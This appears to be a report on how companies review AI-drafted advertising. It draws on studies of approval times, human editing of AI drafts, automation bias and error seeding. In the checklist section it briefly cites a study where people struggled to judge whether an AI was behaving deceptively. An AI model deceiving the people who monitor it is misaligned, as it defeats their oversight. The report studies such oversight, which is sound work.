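Most available figures on approval times come from companies that sell software or services for reviewing drug and medical device promotion. These companies have an interest in making approval look slow and fixable, so their figures are weak evidence. Vodori, a software vendor, reports an average of 14.8 days per job in 2025, up from 13.8 in 2024. Review took 7.6 of the 14.8 days. Veeva, another vendor, gives an average of 20 days in Europe. *From Checkpoint to Input*, by Klick, a marketing agency that promotes its own approach to review, cites the consultancy EY's figure of 24 days for 2024. The companies may measure from different starting and end points, so the differences between these numbers mean little.

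In Vodori's data, legal reviewers approved 55.7% of items in the first round, compared with 79.2% for marketing reviewers. If all four professions it lists (marketing, medical, regulatory and legal) reviewed every item and decided independently, only 19% of items would get everyone's approval in the first round, and the average item would need at least 1.8 rounds. Vodori reports an average of 1.5, so either reviewers tend to object to the same items or many items don't go to all four professions.

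Lawyers also take the longest. Vodori's *How does review time differ by role during the PRC process* reports just over eight days for legal review, just over three for medical and regulatory review, and two and a half for marketing. Vodori suggests that there are often fewer lawyers and that they have other urgent work. Most of the eight days is therefore probably spent waiting. If a lawyer spends one hour reading an item over eight working days of eight hours each, reading takes up less than 2% of the time, and a tool that halved the reading time would hardly change the approval date.

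Vodori also reports a median of 6.4 days at companies that frequently improve their review systems, compared with 14.5 days at those that make fewer changes. This doesn't show that the improvements caused the difference, because companies with simpler products or more reviewers may find it easier both to review material quickly and to improve their systems.

When approval takes most of the time, faster writing can shorten the process only slightly. If a marketer spends two days writing a brochure and approval takes another 14.8 days, an AI model that wrote it instantly would shorten the whole process by only 12%. The approval figures don't show whether AI drafting has made approval itself faster or slower.

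## Does human editing make AI content better or worse?

Human editing seems to improve weak AI drafts and worsen strong ones, at least by ratings of overall quality. The evidence comes from short office tasks, advertising copy and scientific abstracts, and none of it measures how well editors handle legal or brand risk. Editing that makes a company's advertisements slightly duller may still save it money if it also removes a rare but expensive mistake.

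### The same grade with any model

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions and randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or none. People with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results out of 7. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, such as choosing a steel supplier, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI about 4.35.

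So AI helped, but a better model didn't help more. Merali also had models do the same tasks alone and compared their grades with each model's training compute, the amount of computation used to train it.

| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker models** | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| **Strong models** | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

The strongest models averaged more than 6. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the models' own grades rose by 0.51 points, while the grades of people who used them stayed flat. The estimate for people is based on 167 participants, and the true change could be between a fall of about 0.33 points and a rise of about 0.27, which is still well below 0.51.

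Merali concludes that people improved weak AI drafts but made strong ones worse. People and the weaker models did better together than either did alone. With the strongest, people would apparently have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unedited.

### Did people spoil the strong drafts?

Merali reports no grades for the drafts that participants received from the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that editing lowered the grade from 6 to 4.35. Participants could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. One who pasted in half the instructions may have received a draft that would have scored 4.5 before any editing. Another may have asked for a few ideas and written the rest herself. Poor prompts, light use and bad editing could each explain part of the gap.

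Pay may have mattered too. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for any grade from 5 to 7, so they had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 7. But the pay scheme can't explain an average below 5. Many people with a strong model missed a bonus that the model's own answer would probably have earned.

The grades for the models alone are also rough, because they come from 109 answers by 11 models, or about ten answers each. If those answers varied as much as the participants' did, an average of 6 could be off by about a point in either direction. A strong model with a true average of 5 would still outscore the people who used it, though by much less.

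Merali's result applies better to marketers who write with AI than to lawyers who approve the finished draft. Company reviewers often change nothing, just as the physicians left many of the AI-drafted patient messages unedited, and a strong draft that is approved unchanged keeps its quality.

The tasks were also short, averaging about 26 minutes, and graders judged general quality. One task asked for a memo on how a skincare brand should respond to a viral video about skin irritation. The instructions mentioned five similar complaints in the past year. A well-organised memo might earn a 6 and still suggest telling customers that nobody had ever complained. A lawyer who replaced that false claim with a cautious sentence might make the memo less persuasive but would remove its most dangerous fault.

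### How a lower average can be worth it

Suppose the heater company has 1,000 AI-written advertisements that would earn an average of $100 each without editing. An editor makes them all a little duller, and the average falls to $95. Ten of the drafts suggest using the heater in a bathroom, and each of these would cost the company $5,000 in refunds and claims if published. The editor corrects six of them.

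| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| **Earnings from 1,000 advertisements** | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| **Dangerous advertisements published** | 10 | 4 |
| **Cost of those advertisements** | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| **Left over** | $50,000 | $75,000 |

Editing makes the typical advertisement worse but leaves the company $25,000 better off, before the editor's pay. It loses $5,000 in earnings and removes six dangerous faults, so it breaks even when each fault would cost the company about $833. For seasonal backgrounds, where a fault might cost $50, the company would do better not to edit the drafts.

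The company in this example gained from the editor's checking but lost from the rewriting. If the editor had corrected the same six faults and changed nothing else, the company would have kept $80,000.

Average grades would hardly reveal the danger. If graders gave ten dangerous advertisements out of 1,000 a 0 and the rest a 6, the average would still be 5.94. An experiment like Merali's could therefore show that editing lowers quality without showing whether it catches dangerous advertisements, which is the main reason for editing.

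### When people edit AI advertisements

The most direct test in advertising is from 2023. Zhang and Gosline (2023) had professional content creators from a large consulting firm, and ChatGPT, produce advertisements and campaign material in four ways:

- the professional wrote alone
- ChatGPT wrote alone
- ChatGPT wrote a draft, and the professional edited it or used it for inspiration and made the final decision
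- the professional wrote a draft, and ChatGPT edited it or used it as a reference and produced the final version

People rated the content higher when ChatGPT wrote it alone or had the last word than when the professional did. Telling them who had made it narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it. By this measure, the professionals' editing made the AI drafts worse, as Merali's account would predict for a strong draft. But some professionals may have put the draft aside and written their own version, and readers' ratings don't measure whether the claims are true.

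Starting from an AI draft can also make a good writer's work worse. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large language model in creative work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with or without AI, and measured clicks on social media. When the model did most of the writing, as a "ghostwriter", it brought no significant benefit, and the experts' advertisements did worse. The text analysis suggests that the experts stayed too close to the AI's wording. Because the study compared them with people who wrote without AI, it shows that starting from the draft held the experts back, but it doesn't show that their editing made the draft worse.

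The largest field test of people working with AI on advertisements found no difference in results between human-AI pairs and human-human pairs. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could write, edit, choose images and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times.

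Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed similarly on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The click rate for the human-AI advertisements was probably between about 6% lower and 4% higher than for the others.

The results were equal even though the work differed. Separate raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Each extra point for text brought only about 3.5% more clicks, so the 0.32-point advantage added about 1%. The human-AI teams' copy was also more alike. Click rates for single advertisements don't measure that similarity, but a brand reviewer who saw 200 of the advertisements together might object to it.

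People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct changes to the copy. Ju and Aral counted every change a person typed, including her own first draft, so someone whose partner writes the first draft will make fewer changes even if she reads it carefully. In the human-AI teams, people who left more of the writing to the AI tended to have better text, but they may have been better at giving instructions.

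Ju and Aral's experiment compares an AI partner with a human one. It can't show whether people improved what the AI wrote, because it had no group in which the AI or a person worked alone. Before the field test, Ju and Aral removed eight advertisements that might have broken moderation rules, for instance because of violent or sexual content. Faults this rare would hardly have changed the average click rate across thousands of advertisements, but even one could have embarrassed the think tank.

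### When AI edits, or nobody does

The AI did the editing in a study by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose that marketers sometimes cite as evidence about mixing human and AI work. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, they compared visual advertisements made by human experts, the same advertisements modified by an AI, and advertisements an AI created from scratch. The advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' work, while the modified ones brought no significant improvement.

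The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the AI's changes to existing images included new backgrounds and faces, and that viewers found the results less realistic. A model that has to fit a new kitchen around an existing bottle has less freedom than one that composes the whole picture. The study didn't test the different problem a designer faces when correcting the label on an AI-generated bottle. Its result supports letting an AI make the whole picture, but not skipping human review of it.

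AI editing of text did better at Meta. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), a model produced 40 refined versions of ten human-written advertisements, and people reviewed the candidates before launch. The best refined version got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, and the top six were all AI-refined. But there were four times as many AI versions, so even if the two groups had been equally good, the top six would all have been AI-refined about 24% of the time.

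The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict what an audience will like. Meta's software had learned from the results of earlier advertising tests, yet the version it ranked highest finished 43rd out of 50. An editor who rewrites a headline to attract more clicks is making the same kind of prediction, but the experiment didn't test whether people predict better than the software.

Some advertisers publish AI images without editing them. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied advertisements on the platform Taboola, where a tool offered advertisers several AI images to choose from. They counted an image as AI-generated only if the advertiser used it unchanged, and compared these images with human-made ones from the same advertiser, campaign and day. Across 4,633 advertisements, average click rates did not differ significantly.

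AI images beat human ones in the study if they didn't look like AI. A brand reviewer might therefore help by rejecting pictures that look artificial, such as those with very intense colours. This is a guess, because nobody in the study screened images this way. Images that pass for human work may also be better in other ways.

An Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company used AI backgrounds that had to meet brand standards. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that the AI backgrounds had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's work. Eighteen months later the figures were 3.38% and 3.24%, so an advantage of about 50% had shrunk to about 4%. The company's vetting evidently didn't prevent good results, but the campaign had no unvetted AI images for comparison, so it is unknown whether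 vetting improved them.

### Do people edit more when they know AI wrote it?

A company might hope that marking a draft as AI-generated would make its reviewers work harder on it. An experiment with scientific abstracts suggests otherwise. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a background in computer science to prepare abstracts for a mock conference. Some received the original abstract of a published paper and others a version by GPT-4o, and the researchers told only half of each group who had written it. Participants earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their version. This table gives the average number of characters they changed:

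| | Not told the source | Told the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written abstract** | 310 | 248 |
| **AI-generated abstract** | 245 | 211 |

People who knew that AI had written the abstract changed slightly less of it than those who didn't know, but the difference could be due to chance. Knowing that a person had written it did reduce editing, perhaps out of respect for the author. When people didn't know the source, they edited the AI versions less than the human ones and found them easier to read, though participants with doctorates edited the AI versions more.

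People willing to use AI for writing edited the abstract less when they learned that AI had written it, while those who were unwilling edited about as much either way. This is another reason to doubt that the most enthusiastic AI users make the best reviewers.

Reviewers who didn't know the source accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups. They never saw the unedited AI versions, so these rates can't show whether the editing helped.

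Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystroke data from this experiment to study how editing changed the abstracts. They used software to score the abstracts before and after each burst of editing, on qualities such as sentence structure and how well ideas connect. Editing tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest. Overall, the AI abstracts became more concise but less clear about who was doing what. The researchers found no general improvement in quality.

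This resembles Merali's result, but part of the pattern would appear even if people edited at random, because almost any change to a passage will raise a very low score or lower a near-perfect one. The scores also measure style, so correcting a false figure doesn't improve them.

Participants with at least a master's degree restructured less and replaced more words and phrases when they learned that AI had written the abstract. This may not hurt style, since replacing text was the most effective way to repair weak passages, but it could be a problem in an advertisement built around a false claim. An editor can correct the heater's wattage by replacing words, but has to start again if the whole text is based on an untested 40% saving.

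The quality of the draft also affects how much people change. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners edited AI-drafted audio descriptions, which tell blind people what a video shows. They deleted more and did more major rewriting when the draft was weak. Even so, the existing wording influenced what they wrote, and some subtle inaccuracies survived. Similarly, an editor may thoroughly rewrite a clumsy heater advertisement but leave the wrong wattage in it.

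## Which changes make human review work better?

Of the changes companies try, showing reviewers the evidence for each claim has the best experimental support, although the gain was small and disappeared as people gained practice. General warnings about AI have the least support. Few of the experiments involved people approving content for publication, so a company can't assume a change will work for its own reviewers. It can test this by planting known mistakes in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

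### Warnings and training

A warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to add and should make reviewers check more carefully. But it doesn't show which items are wrong, so reviewers may reject more correct items as well as more wrong ones.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Nineteen students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a short introduction.

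| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted wrong answers** | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| **Rejected right answers** | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the difference in rejected right answers was statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect on wrong answers could be between a fall of about 27 points and a rise of 13. Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times, compared with about 17 if they had guessed among the four remaining options.

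Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies in which a short text made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that calls for scepticism tended to lower people's performance in a study by its members, which used a test with geometric shapes and an AI whose advice got worse over time.

Reviewers can still be misled by AI errors after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got recommendations with planted errors in three cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the others across all six. If the errors didn't affect their scores on the other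 three cases, they lost about 28 points on the faulty ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils questioned a model, judged its answers and tried again when the answers were poor. When these pupils used a vague prompt two days later, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Both groups were about equally willing to use good prompts. Which classes attended depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The pupils also didn't have to check facts against an outside source, which is much of a reviewer's job.

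A two-hour session for six reviewers takes 12 working hours. The session would probably be most useful if they practised on the company's own past faults, such as a heater advertisement that left out the bathroom warning.

### Forming a judgement first

Another remedy, known as cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but the most effective versions were often the most frustrating to use.

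Buçinca and colleagues tested a decision aid that can hide its advice until the person has reached her own view. A reviewer can't judge an advertisement before she sees it, so the nearest equivalent is to read the brief and list the claims and warnings the advertisement should contain before opening the draft. That should help most with omissions, but there appears to be no trial of it in marketing. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites work in which forced reflection, including designs that made people read first, may have made automation bias worse.

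Ghosh and colleagues tested whether making reviewers reflect on an AI's plan for a draft helps them recognise whether the draft is faulty. They asked 214 people to review five AI-written drafts, such as a news summary and a set of meeting minutes, each with the AI's plan for writing it. Three of the plans contained a mistake that carried over into the draft. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others did both. None of these groups was significantly better than a control group at recognising whether a draft was faulty.

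People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changed steps, but that doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. In an adjusted analysis, looking for assumptions is linked to less accurate feedback than the control group gave, although the raw averages show the opposite. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were easy and which were hard, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round.

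If writing the list takes three minutes per item, the heater company would spend 2.5 hours a month on its 50 high-tier items and 50 hours on all 1,000, so it would make sense to start with the high tier.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the most relevant experiment because its participants checked AI-generated content. They judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, written its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this work. The table gives people's accuracy on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

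| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the fact-checker** | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Those plus reasoning and verdict** | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Showing the search results and quotations was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Someone who sees only a quotation has to decide whether it supports the sentence. If she also sees a verdict and a reason, she can skip that step, which improves accuracy when the verdict is right but reduces it when the verdict is wrong.

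The benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the difficult ones, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people were less accurate with the full output, including verdicts and confidence, than with no help.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research with a similar result. Explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) considered explanations important for judging ChatGPT's reliability, but they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong.

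For the claim "cuts heating bills by 40%", the draft should therefore quote the sentence from the test report that gives the figure and link to its page. If the draft links only to the whole report, the lawyer has to search for the figure. A marketer who already has the report can add the quotation in a minute or two, but checking takes longer. Jain and colleagues' participants rated about 14 sentences an hour, so a report with 100 factual sentences would take about seven hours. Links also won't help the lawyer notice that the bathroom warning is missing.

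### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to direct reviewers to the parts most likely to be wrong. *HoT* (2025) tested a different kind, which linked the reasoning in AI answers to supporting facts in the question. In a study of 63 students, these highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds. *HoT* also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

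Software that marks doubtful passages misses many errors. *SpanUQ* (2026) looked for claims that a model changed when it answered the same question repeatedly, and had people check 2,000 passages:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked as doubtful** | 226 | 65 |
| **Not marked** | 147 | 1,562 |

A reviewer who read only the marked passages would read about 15% of all passages and see 61% of the errors. Most of the other errors were claims that the model got wrong in the same way every time, so they looked like confident answers. The model was small and is now old, but *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that subtle unsupported passages were hard to detect reliably even for the most capable model tested.

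Reviewers can therefore use highlights more safely to decide what to read first than to decide what to skip. *SpanUQ* measured how good the highlights were, but not how reviewers would use them.

### Dividing the check into questions

A checklist replaces "is this advertisement acceptable?" with smaller questions that a reviewer can answer one at a time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on questions where an AI model had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, sent a fifth of these to people and combined the answers.

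Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources and the participants were not experts.

Dividing the work made no difference when people had to judge whether an AI was being deceptive. The model had split each conversation into questions about its topic, such as gardening advice, and included none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A heater checklist could fail in the same way. A reviewer might tick off the wattage, price, logo and tone of an advertisement that shows the heater beside a bathtub, because the list has no question about whether anyone could get hurt. The list needs that question, and someone has to add new ones after each incident.

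### Fewer items and more readers

Rotating reviewers is meant to keep them alert. Limiting the volume they review gives them time to read but delays some items. Both measures are sensible, but no published experiment appears to have tested either on AI-generated content.

Reviewers can lose the benefit of experience when they rotate between products. Jain and colleagues' participants improved by more than seven points with practice, and a lawyer who moves to a new product every month would keep starting again. Varying the kind of item she reviews during the day may be better than moving her to unfamiliar products.

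More readers per item can help if they judge separately. In Jain and colleagues' first round, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. This took an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, which would be impractical for a company except on its riskiest claims.

### What a green result does to the reviewer

A second AI can check the draft before a person sees it. It costs little per item and doesn't get tired, but published catch rates vary widely. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports a catch rate of about 48% for factual errors but only 19% for omissions. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71%. The tests used different texts and errors, so a company can't assume its own checker will match any of these figures.

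The checker can also change how carefully people read. If it shows a green light, a reviewer may assume the advertisement is sound and skim it. Suppose the heater company's reviewer catches 60% of the 50 faulty advertisements on her own. The company then gives her a checker, which flags 20 of the 50. She catches 18 of those, but the other 30 now reach her with a green light, so she may skim them.

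| | Caught among 20 flagged | Caught among 30 green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No checker** | – | – | 30 |
| **Checker, equally careful** | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| **Checker, less careful with green items** | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The checking software helps if the reviewer reads the advertisements it marks green as carefully as she did before. If she catches fewer than 40% of the faulty advertisements among them, the company publishes more faulty advertisements than it did without the software.

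The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Jain and colleagues found that people did worse when they saw a wrong AI verdict with reasons or a confidence level, but their result combines faulty sentences that the AI had passed with sound ones it had rejected. The risk seems real for a company like Mondelez, whose reviewers know that every item has already passed 16 tests.

False alarms also do damage. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), showed people political headlines with an AI's fact-checks. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks didn't make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. One reason the AI's checks didn't help was that people believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly called them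 false.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The trial gave 72 physicians AI recommendations for six cases, three with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate the AI generally was, and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, or show what happened when the light was green and the recommendation was wrong. The physicians were also diagnosing patients, so the result may not apply to people approving text.

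A company can reduce the risk by showing reviewers only the flags and never an approval. It could also hide the flags until reviewers have recorded their own judgement. With a label such as "checked for banned words, not for evidence", the lawyer at least knows what she still has to do. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module on the experiment with Greek teachers, suggests dealing with false alarms by asking the AI to quote the exact words it objects to, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

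Marketers should keep their own opinions out of the prompt. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that people's mistakes spread into an AI's replies and made its advice worse. Training reduced this but did not eliminate it.

Some companies may want to let software decide the cases where its confidence is high. In Jain and colleagues' study, accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the rest, with quotations, to people gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But 85% of the sentences would have gone unchecked, and by the paper's figures about 125 of those 1,638 verdicts were wrong. This is no longer human-in-the-loop review, and it wouldn't meet the European Commission's definition of human review. Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points, partly because the AI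 was often just as confident when it was wrong.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

To learn how well its own reviewers work, the heater company can have someone outside the review team copy sound advertisements and put one mistake in each. The copies then go through the normal queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but a different 50 mistakes might give a different result. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of

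(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.70, n is 50 and z is 1.96. This comes to about 56% to 81%. More seeded errors would narrow the interval:

| Seeded errors | Caught | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Ten errors are far too few to rank reviewers, and even 50 may not show whether a remedy worked. Suppose the company introduces a checklist and reviewers then catch 41 of 50 new errors, or 82%. The true change in the catch rate could still be between a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of 29. The company would need about 200 errors in each round to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point improvement.

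The calculation also assumes that each error tests the reviewer independently. If all 50 copies lack the same bathroom warning, a reviewer who doesn't know about the warning will miss the error in every copy, and the company will learn little more from all 50 than from one.

The result can also be used to estimate how many real faults got through. If reviewers caught 28 real faults in the same period and their catch rate is 70%, there were about 40 in total, and about 12 were missed. The ends of the interval give a range of about 7 to 22 missed faults.

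That estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong figures and 40% of missing warnings. If the company plants 40 wrong figures and 10 missing warnings, she will catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%. If the real errors are 20% wrong figures and 80% missing warnings, she will catch only half of them.

Obvious errors are the easiest to invent. Litvak had to discard his first set because AI models found nearly all of them, and he got good errors only when he deleted text as well as inserting mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues chose mistakes that a model could plausibly make by misreading the task. A company can start with errors from its rejected drafts and complaints, but it should add faults that rarely appear there, especially omissions.

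Someone must also confirm that each planted error is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can find flaws in research designs. To check the planted flaws, people saw the original and altered versions side by side and chose the sounder one before learning what had changed. They then rated the flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid. A lawyer and an engineer could do the same for the heater advertisements, as long as they don't review the altered copies later.

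Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To learn how often reviewers reject good work, the company also needs advertisements that experts have confirmed are sound. It can use the unaltered originals if they go to reviewers who haven't seen the altered copies.

The company must remove every seeded error before publication, including those that reviewers missed and approved. Otherwise, it will publish a false claim that it wrote on purpose. The person who plants the errors should keep a list of them, and the publishing system should block the listed items even if a reviewer approves them. The safest method is to plant errors only in copies with their own identification numbers, never in the live file. The copies must also stay out of the reference library, or the model may repeat the errors in later drafts.

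Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Too many planted errors would make them unusually alert. Planting fifty in one month would double the number of faulty items in the heater company's queue, while planting ten a month would add only a fifth. The company should promptly show reviewers which errors they missed, since quick feedback may be why Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers.

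### Why approval rates and edit counts mislead

Many companies track how often reviewers approve items, because the software records it. But an approval rate doesn't show which items a reviewer rejected. A reviewer who rejects 30 faulty advertisements and 38 sound ones has the same approval rate as one who rejects 4 faulty ones and 64 sound ones.

Total rejection rates can mislead a manager, as Puppart and Aru's results show. Students who read a short introduction rejected 32% of ChatGPT's answers, and those who read a longer text rejected 44%. A manager who saw only these totals might conclude that the longer text had made students more critical, but about seven in ten of the additional rejections were of correct answers.

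Edit counts also don't measure whether reviewers catch errors. In the study of AI-drafted patient messages, some physicians edited a draft but left the dangerous error in it. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants who looked for assumptions then changed their rating of a draft significantly more often than the control group did, but they were not significantly better at recognising faulty drafts.

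Time spent on review is no substitute either. The students who took longer over wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, but those who took longer over right answers tended to reject more of them, so a slow reviewer may be careful or just unsure.

A company also can't judge how well reviewers are doing by asking them. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for hospital doctors that raised the share who felt confident about appraising AI output from 60.4% to 79.5%. The reported results come from surveys, so they don't show whether the doctors caught more errors.
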